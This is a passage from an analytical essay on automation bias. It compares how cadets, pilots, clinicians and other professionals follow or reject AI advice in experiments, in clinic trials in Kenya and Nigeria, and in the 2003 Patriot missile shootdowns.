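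Natural errors also differ from planted ones because they often occur in cases that people find difficult too. Suppose that clinicians working alone make the same mistake as the machine in 40% of the cases it gets wrong, but would give a particular wrong answer in only 5% of ordinary cases. Even if they ignored the machine, they would appear to follow 40% of its natural errors but only 5% of errors planted in ordinary cases. Hospital and laboratory results might therefore differ even if real stakes had no effect.

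### Whether stronger stimuli are worth the harm

The main argument for stronger stimuli is that a mistaken conclusion could endanger people in real fires, who never agreed to take part in research and may have to rely on a robot that its designers have tested only on relaxed students. Volunteers in a staged fire have given their agreement, and researchers can watch over them. Wagner thinks nobody should deploy an evacuation robot until its developer has shown that it will do no harm, which is difficult to show without realistic tests. The World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* also lists scientific rigour among the Declaration's ethical concerns, and a study too mild to answer its question wastes its participants' time.

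This argument holds only if stronger stimuli give more accurate answers, which researchers have not established. The smoke experiment exposed people to a risk of panic without settling whether they trusted the robot or the university. A pain suit can hurt only the person wearing it. It might help researchers study people escaping from danger, but it can't reproduce the stakes for a drone operator or a doctor, whose mistakes mostly harm someone else.

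The virtual-heights experiment showed that milder methods can also change behaviour without hurting anyone. Researchers who want to go beyond such methods could randomly assign consenting participants to wear the suit with the pain on or off. If both groups followed the robot equally often, later studies would have little reason to use the pain. If the rates differed, researchers would know the pain affected the decision, but would still need evidence from real emergencies to tell which group behaved more realistically.

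## Do trained professionals behave like lay participants?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers, but soldiers, pilots and emergency managers will make many of the decisions that worry researchers. These professionals may over-rely on AI less than lay participants do, because they have practised the task and some have seen machines fail at it. But their training may also have taught them to follow procedures and trust their equipment, which could increase over-reliance.

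*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared future army officers with civilians on the same military task. The future officers switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice less than half as often as the civilians.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

The future officers were 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, they kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

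Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to check: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to decide, with part of the aircraft hidden. They could still work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but in the harder ones they might not see one of the features.

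After the first answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification. Participants read that the team member was either an AI or a human analyst, and that it had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomly decided whether the advice was right, regardless of the description. Participants then kept or changed their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, because 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice would produce about 524 rounds with advice. Including those rounds roughly halves the rate, because they contain no wrong advice to follow.

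The researchers' statistical model uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. It predicts that cadets switch to the wrong answer in 8.3% of these rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These are better estimates of how often bad advice changed someone's mind, but they leave out cases where the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI.

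Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to take good advice. These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, cadets rejected its advice in nearly nine in ten of those rounds. But the researchers counted any unchanged answer as a rejection, so most of these "rejections" could come from cadets who already agreed with the AI.

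The two groups may have treated correct advice quite differently. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the real rounds were just as accurate, cadets received about 59 valid corrections and accepted about half, while the public received about 380 and accepted about a fifth. Practice was easier than the real rounds, so the true difference could be much smaller, but the similar percentages don't show that the groups were equally reluctant to accept correct advice.

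The article is also inconsistent about how often people changed their answers overall. Its tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Cadets switched about three fifths as often as the public in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates.

The human analyst allows a comparison between AI and human advice that the drone task did not. According to the text, the public changed 12.1% of their answers after advice from an AI and 11.1% after advice from a human. The cadets changed 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference between AI and human advice was statistically significant. Much of what looks like deference to AI in this task may therefore be deference to advice in general.

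Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had read, although the well-tested advisers in this experiment were right no more often than the others.

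### Why the cadets did better

Military training is only one possible reason for the difference. Members of the public got 52% of the practice questions right, barely better than guessing between two answers, even though they had a guide and no time limit. Many may not have understood the task or tried very hard, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer. The statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy, but five two-option questions are a crude measure of skill and effort, so differences in both may still affect the result.

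The two surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and most people's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. But they also attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to tools that spread after 2022, and those tools could have made young civilians more familiar with AI too.

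The cadets all attended one American institution, while the public came from nine countries, and the model doesn't adjust for country. Only 45% of the cadets the course director emailed completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. American university students surveyed in the same month for the same reward would have been a much better comparison group.

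The cadets had completed basic training, but they weren't yet officers and they weren't in combat. They answered a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, with no commander waiting for a decision and no one's life depending on it. The study is good evidence that these future officers resist bad advice on a screen better than the young civilians did, but much weaker evidence about how they will behave when they command troops.

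Knowledge of AI is another possible explanation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the original survey of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Japan and Australia. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to be overconfident in it, and people with more knowledge to see its limits. They combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. On their fitted curve, the probability of switching after AI advice rises from 20% at the bottom of the index to 25%, then falls to 16% at the top. The 16% is an extrapolation, because no participant scored above 0.86, where the published equation gives about 19%.

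The switching curve peaks at an index of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, which suggests that a typical cadet would be near the peak. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, at around 0.2, which would put cadets past the peak. In the West Point model, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so it is a weak explanation for the cadets' advantage.

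However, among people who did badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn found that those with more background in AI switched more selectively. The share of their consequential switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Knowing about AI may therefore help people judge when to follow its advice, even if it doesn't reduce how often they follow it.

People who were better at the task were less likely to defer to an AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got every round right changed 18%. When the advice came from a human analyst with extensive testing and training, people at every skill level changed about 24% of their answers.

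### Differences between tasks and differences between people

The aircraft rates look far lower than the 58.3% and 67.3% in the drone task, partly because the denominators differ. Holbrook and colleagues reported reversals as a share of the rounds in which the robot disagreed, while the aircraft rates are shares of all rounds with advice. If the advice is right at random half the time, it contradicts people in half the rounds, however accurate they are. Doubling the aircraft rates therefore makes them roughly comparable to the drone rates, provided that people hardly ever switched when the adviser agreed with them.

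| Task and participants | Published switching rate | Approximate share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes, students | 58.3% of disagreements | 58% |
| Drone strikes, adults online | 67.3% of disagreements | 67% |
| Aircraft, adults in nine countries | 23% of rounds with advice | 46% |
| Aircraft, matched public | 23% or 11.6% of rounds with advice | 46% or 23% |
| Aircraft, cadets | 14% or 6.5% of rounds with advice | 28% or 13% |

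*Where two rates appear, the first comes from the article's tables and the second from its text.*

The drone results imply that when the robot was wrong, students switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 38% of the time. In the easier aircraft rounds, the public did so 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The gap between students and the public, the two lay groups, is about 20 percentage points, twice the gap between the public and cadets, although each rate is roughly half the previous one. The choice of task therefore seems to matter at least as much as military training, even if differences between the two lay samples explain some of the gap.

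Participants in the drone task relied only on memory. In the aircraft task, people could use the guide to work out an answer, and they learned from feedback during practice how well they were doing. The advice was right about half the time in both tasks, but only people who could work out the answers themselves had a chance of noticing. A cadet who saw an adviser misidentify an obvious enemy aircraft had reason to doubt the next recommendation.

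One result from the nine-country survey counts against this explanation. If people rely on advice when they can't check it, they should switch much more often in the harder rounds, which hid a whole feature, but switching was only about three percentage points higher. Perhaps the public used the guide so little that losing a feature hardly affected them. Testing whether the cadets' advantage shrinks in the harder rounds would be better, but Kahn and colleagues compared the groups' responses to wrong advice only in the easier rounds.

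An older experiment shows that people can ignore reliable evidence in front of them. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a basic flight simulation with 80 students. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

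The aid gave six false instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%. Only one student followed none. The aid also failed to mention six real events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

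These students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so they did not overtrust it in the strict sense. They made errors because they didn't check, and those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. The aircraft task may have produced fewer errors partly because participants had only one thing to do. An operator who has to fly, navigate and answer the radio could behave more like Skitka's students than like the cadets, even with an accurate gauge in view.

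### Pilots in the simulator

In the same period, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* tested professional pilots on simulated flights in a computerised cockpit, where they could miss events or follow false prompts. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in the simulator shut down an engine after a false message that it was on fire.

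The pilots did worse than the students, but this doesn't show that pilots are more gullible, because they face a trade-off that students pressing buttons for gauges do not. An airliner with two engines can fly on one, whereas a real fire can destroy the aircraft, so shutting down the engine may be sensible even if the warning is probably false. If ignoring a real fire is 50 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot should act on any warning with more than about a 2% chance of being true. Checking other instruments first would also delay the response to a real fire.

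Accountability instructions may affect pilots less than students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots already answer for what happens on their flights, so an experimenter's instruction may add little to the responsibility they feel. An intervention that works on students may therefore fail on professionals who already do what it is meant to encourage.

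### What expertise protects against

Training can reduce particular errors without making people more careful in general. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and some learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Neither adding a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every prompt significantly changed either kind of error.

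*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports the opposite pattern. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen the misses learned not to rely on the absence of an alarm, and later made fewer errors of omission. But they did not learn to check the system's diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones just as often as the others did.

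Both experiments are small or use students, but they help explain the pessimistic conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). This review found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results show that training can still reduce errors without eliminating them. It removed about a third of the students' commission errors, which would be worthwhile in a cockpit, but they still followed 43% of the false instructions.

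Professional experience may also strengthen a preference for humans over AI. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, had 37 student and 37 operational military pilots choose between information from a human and from an AI during a simulated ground-attack mission. The researchers told them how reliable each source was. When the two were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, and the operational pilots did so more strongly. This preference does no harm when the sources are equally reliable, but it would become under-reliance if pilots kept choosing the human when the AI was better. The operational pilots were also older, so the difference between the groups may not come from expertise.

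Professionals' beliefs about what AI can do may sometimes matter more than their training. *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports a crisis simulation with national security professionals. They became wary and less assertive when AI seemed to be shaping events, but not when AI was absent or gave analysts limited help. Their reactions depended partly on their training. Among those who thought AI could fully replace their profession, the caution disappeared and training made little difference.

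The VCU Wilder School, where Whyte works, says this was a small group among almost 700 American and European professionals, and that its members accepted risks and forged ahead recklessly. But Whyte writes in the abstract that the participants came from across the United States. More importantly, the simulation measured how boldly people acted in a crisis involving AI, not how often they followed wrong advice, so its results can't confirm or contradict the West Point rates.

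Professionals' accounts of their own caution are a poor substitute for those rates. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none wrote that they had followed it blindly. But few people would describe themselves that way, and Skitka's students also doubted their aid while following its directions. The cadets and the matched public scored almost the same on general trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59) but responded very differently to wrong advice.

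Expertise probably protects people best when they can use it to reach their own answer and have time to do so. That would explain why cadets who could identify the aircraft kept more of their right answers. Expertise protects people much less when they are busy, when a machine fails to raise an alarm, or when procedures require them to act before they can check. A skilled analyst who has to approve a target every few seconds, for example, may have no more chance to use that skill than a student trying to remember a symbol. The mix of these conditions differs between professions such as medicine and policing, so the cadets' 8.3% is not a general rate for trained people.

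## Do simulated medical decisions predict what clinicians do?

Clinicians usually have more ways to check a machine's advice than drone operators do, because they can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague. Clinics also record the advice and what staff did with it, so researchers can compare simulations with practice more directly than for missile strikes.

### Deciding whom to treat first

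Triage means ranking patients by urgency when staff can't treat everyone at once. In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran triage trials with military medics, using methods from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics worked through desktop scenarios, then mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality. Their choices showed how they set priorities, for example whether they would treat an injured attacker before a victim or favour someone from a similar military background.

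The medics then reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it. The other medic was an AI that either shared their priorities or had different ones. The medics learned that it was an AI only after the exercise.

The researchers deliberately chose dilemmas with no correct answer. An AI can't be reliable or unreliable at such a task, so the trial measures how willing people are to delegate, not whether they trust the AI too much. A medic who delegates to an AI with the same priorities may be choosing sensibly, so a high rate of delegation would not be a sign of over-reliance.

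Hiding the AI's identity lets researchers test whether shared priorities encourage delegation without interference from people's opinions of AI, but medics might respond differently if they knew the system was a machine. Dstl's account gives no delegation rates, so we can't yet tell whether virtual casualties changed anyone's willingness to delegate. To measure overtrust in triage, researchers would need patients whose correct priority order is known and an AI that sometimes gets that order wrong.

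### When clinicians receive wrong advice

Questions in experiments on diagnosis and treatment do have right answers. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 21 short fictional cases to 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each case came with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected about 16% of the right ones.

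Unlike participants in the drone task, these clinicians learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and they won or lost points for their decision. The feedback doesn't seem to have made them more careful. Twenty-eight of the 68 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, and an average of 51% accepted the later ones. But every case was different, so the later errors may have been harder to spot.

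The participants could still tell good advice from bad somewhat. They correctly accepted or rejected the advice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted all of it. But they never gave their own diagnosis first, so the 50% includes mistakes they would have made without the AI. Also, most of them were nurses judging diagnoses that a physician would often make.

Specialists resisted wrong advice more often in an experiment that used an AI's natural errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. In the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their answer 65% of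 the time.

The physicians' overall results suggest under-reliance, even though they lost a third of those right answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model, but the published counts imply that the model was right in 87.5% of the same decisions, so physicians would have done better by following it every time. They switched from a right answer to wrong advice 17 times, but failed to correct 61 mistakes when the model had the right answer.

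Citations seem to have made errors more persuasive. Physicians kept their own right answer in eight of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. However, Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the supportive citations, so some errors may have been more plausible to begin with, which would have affected both physicians' ratings of the citations and their final answers.

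Training in AI doesn't prevent these mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

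The physicians who received flawed advice named the correct leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole drop occurred in the three flawed cases, accuracy in those cases was about 62%. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants did so, so these figures don't measure how often physicians followed the flawed advice. Accuracy probably fell further among those who read it.

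A later trial with the same basic design suggests that physicians follow some bad advice because they can't tell how reliable it is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received six recommendations, three of which contained errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating that three other language models gave each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

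The largest drop in accuracy was in a mammography study. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

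When the AI suggested the correct BI-RADS category, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When the AI suggested a wrong category, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. The three groups therefore followed at most about 80%, 75% and 55% of the wrong suggestions. The true rates could be lower, because some radiologists may have chosen a different wrong category from the one the AI suggested.

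*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found little sign that learning from patients' outcomes protects clinicians from over-relying on AI. Its two experiments involved 105 and 118 people who said they were physicians. Each participant decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and participants could have discovered this because they saw whether each patient recovered.

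In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Participants treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. As a result, the second group had about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Participants still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other.

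Participants also rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. When it worked, they gave it 70 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. When it did nothing, they gave it 68 and 47. The ratings barely differed, so participants learned very little from the recoveries about either the labels or the drug. Following the labels also kept participants from seeing evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug.

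Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, which suggests that results from lay volunteers can predict the direction of physicians' errors in this kind of task. It is less clear that the errors were specific to AI, since no group saw labels from a human expert. The researchers also acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be reasonable when a disease is completely unfamiliar.

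| Task | Clinicians | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short primary care cases | 68, mostly nurses | 52% | 50% |
| Dermatology questions | 46 physicians | about 13% | 35% when the physician had first been right |
| Written cases with ChatGPT | 22 physicians given flawed advice | 50% | no rate; 14 points fewer correct diagnoses |
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 24% | at most 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
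| Invented disease | 223 self-reported physicians | labels carried no information | no rate; treatment differed by 34 to 42 points between labels |

These results don't give a single rate for clinicians, and some experiments have found that clinicians rely on AI too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether a language model would help physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access must have left much of its good advice unused.

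### From test cases to real patients

In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues compared how the same radiologists read the same screening mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory, without advice from AI. The radiologists were more accurate in the clinic and differed less from one another there. If people rely on advice more when their own judgment is weaker, laboratory studies could overestimate how often radiologists follow wrong advice at work.

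That is only an inference, because none of the experiments with wrong advice described above, and none of the trials with real patients below, measured over-reliance on AI in the same clinicians both in a simulation and at work. Comparing their rates therefore also means comparing different people, tasks and machines.

Written cases can predict some aspects of practice reasonably well. Peabody and colleagues compared doctors' answers to vignettes with how the same doctors treated actors posing as patients. Vignettes gave a better estimate of the quality of care than medical charts did. But both methods tested doctors' judgment without AI advice. A doctor who treats a written case correctly may still abandon the right decision when an AI recommends a wrong one, so the study is weak support for using vignettes to measure over-reliance.

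Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) came closer to practice in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, which tested AI advice with real patients at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, so no patient received care based on the model's advice.

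The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so their low following rate is not evidence of good judgment. Like Ben in the earlier example, they chose badly when to defer, but they deferred less often than he did.

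In the same study, academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans written with AI advice, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Reviewers who rely on written plans in a simulation could therefore mistake a better document for better care. With the model's advice, health workers also ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

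### What clinicians do with advice in live care

Researchers can't plant errors in live care, so field studies depend on the mistakes systems happen to make. The most detailed records come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult system uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. A green mark means it found no problem, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red alert requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing, though the clinician can still reject it.

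*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without an AI decision support system. The system also ran for the clinicians without access, but hid its alerts, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. The researchers counted how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved.

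During the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who didn't. Penda reviewed the alerts, found that they were generally good, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring useful advice. After Penda coached staff individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, they acted on more of the alerts. An hour-long simulation would not have shown this change.

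Over the whole study, independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the system. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from a later randomised trial at Penda. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

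A red alert resembles the robot's disagreement in the drone task, in which participants reversed 58.3% or 67.3% of their answers. The Kenyan rate is higher, at 77%, if partial adherence counts as following, but much lower, at about 20%, if only full adherence counts. The drone task allowed only two answers, so it can't predict which parts of a treatment plan someone will change.

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, also seem to adapt AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians who disagreed with an AI probably reconsidered their own plan and moved it partway towards the AI's advice. This sometimes helped them overcome the AI's poor performance. An experiment that only lets them accept or reject each recommendation would remove that safeguard.

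Experts in the Kenyan trial rated 91.8% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but they considered clinicians justified in only 28.4% of their decisions about whether to follow the alerts. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved advice the experts considered good, so under-reliance seems to have been much more common than over-reliance.

This doesn't show that the clinicians were good at resisting bad advice. The experts judged only 42 of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the overall following rates are compatible with clinicians accepting all or none of them. Even an exact count of how many of those alerts were followed would give an imprecise rate. If clinicians had followed half of the 42, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

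Agweyu and colleagues also found that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. As in Nigeria, reviewers preferred the notes written with AI, but the evidence that patients benefited was much weaker. Reviewers linked no serious harm to the system, but harm from a few wrong alerts could easily go unnoticed among 9,691 patients.

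Another live trial looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments from notes by doctors who had not. The classifier did little better than chance. This makes widespread copying unlikely, but a doctor who copied one serious error among many ordinary cases would barely affect the result.

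### Why the clinic may differ from the laboratory

Diseases are usually much rarer in practice than in a test. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) tested radiologists on images from 200 women, 30 of whom had cancer. In routine screening, the share is generally below one in 100. If a program flagged 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy women, about 61% of the women it flagged in the test would have cancer, compared with less than 9% in routine screening.

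| | Test set with 15% cancers | Screening with 0.5% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer if the program flags the image | 61% | 4% |
| Chance of cancer if it doesn't | 1 in 52 | about 1 in 1,800 |

Radiologists who know that disease is rare in the clinic should reject many more of the AI's flags there, which would reduce errors of commission. But an unmarked image is also much more likely to be healthy, so they have less reason to search it carefully. This should increase errors of omission, which an experiment that measures only commission would not detect.

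Machine errors are also often rarer in practice than in experiments. For *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) used a program that identifies pills correctly 98.5% of the time, but selected images on which it was right only about 79% of the time so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which trust fell more after an error than it rose after a success.

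Pharmacists who see errors regularly are therefore likely to be more suspicious than those who use the program at work. Pharmacists at work would then follow a larger share of the wrong advice, but could still make fewer mistakes from it in total. A pharmacist who followed half of the wrong advice at 79% accuracy would make about ten such mistakes in 100 prescriptions, compared with one or two for a pharmacist who followed all of it at 98.5% accuracy.

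A heavy workload makes advice harder to check, so it should increase over-reliance when accepting the advice is the easiest option. But at Penda, acting on an alert often meant extra work. Some clinicians had already explained their plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it, and others saw so many alerts that they might begin to ignore them. In that situation, a heavy workload leads to under-reliance.

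The laboratory evidence on time pressure is limited. Choudhury and colleagues gave half of their participants 45 seconds per case and the other half unlimited time, and both groups accepted about 50% of the wrong advice. But the two groups saw different cases, so the similar rates don't prove that time made no difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a more demanding situation, in which suggestions arrived while doctors were still talking to a simulated patient, and also found signs of over-reliance.

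Liability, like other forms of accountability, could make clinicians rely on AI less or more. It gives them a reason to check the AI's advice, but overriding that advice leaves a record that a lawyer or manager could use against them if the patient gets worse.

Penda's incentives could cause this without a lawsuit. Its managers tracked how often clinicians left an alert red, and recognised those who used the system well. A clinician who correctly rejected a bad alert could look worse on this measure. The later review found that most alerts were sound, so the pressure to follow them probably improved care overall, but it likely also increased over-reliance on the few that were wrong.

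Working with colleagues should usually reduce over-reliance, because they can catch mistakes that a participant working alone would miss. The Nigerian health workers said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of their patients to a physician, so many of their revised plans would never have reached a patient. Colleagues can also encourage people to follow the AI, as Penda intended when it chose enthusiastic users to coach others.

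Seeing the patient can also help clinicians reject wrong advice, because they can learn things the model doesn't know, but only if they know what to look for. The Nigerian health workers met every patient and still barely filtered the advice. If they failed to ask about a symptom, it was missing from both their own reasoning and the notes they gave the model. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

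After months of use, clinicians probably follow a system more if it is usually right, which increases the risk when it fails. They may also learn from it and need it less. Over the first Kenyan study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the system, which suggests they were learning to avoid the problems it flagged. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance could instead erode clinicians' skills. Each Kenyan study lasted less than three months, too short to show which effect would be stronger after years of use.

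## What do records from combat, policing and driving show?

Penda's clinics recorded both the advice clinicians followed and the advice they rejected. Public evidence from combat consists mostly of disasters and narrow escapes, and commentators cite a few of these as proof that soldiers trust machines too much or too little. Records of police shootings and car crashes also mostly cover things going wrong, but researchers in those fields have tested whether simulation results change with different people or more realistic conditions.

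### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at ballistic missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Army later asked its research laboratory to explain the shootdowns. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) concludes that years of poor design, training and staffing had created the conditions for automation bias. It quotes the Army's classified inquiries, which described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

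The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, agreed that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But it said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had caused a failure.

The Tornado case most resembles an experiment in which people receive wrong advice. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot operators fired in self-defence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's crew thought this equipment was working. The operators therefore lacked a signal that might have contradicted the software.

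Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the F/A-18 case was different. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby so they could double-check targets before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless someone stops it, so a launcher fired at once. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18.

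The officer either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot about it under pressure. The officer misunderstood what the machine would do, rather than deciding to accept its advice. The drone task couldn't produce this error because its robot only gave advice and never fired. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, which Hawley considers hindsight bias.

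### The airliner shot down by the USS Vincennes

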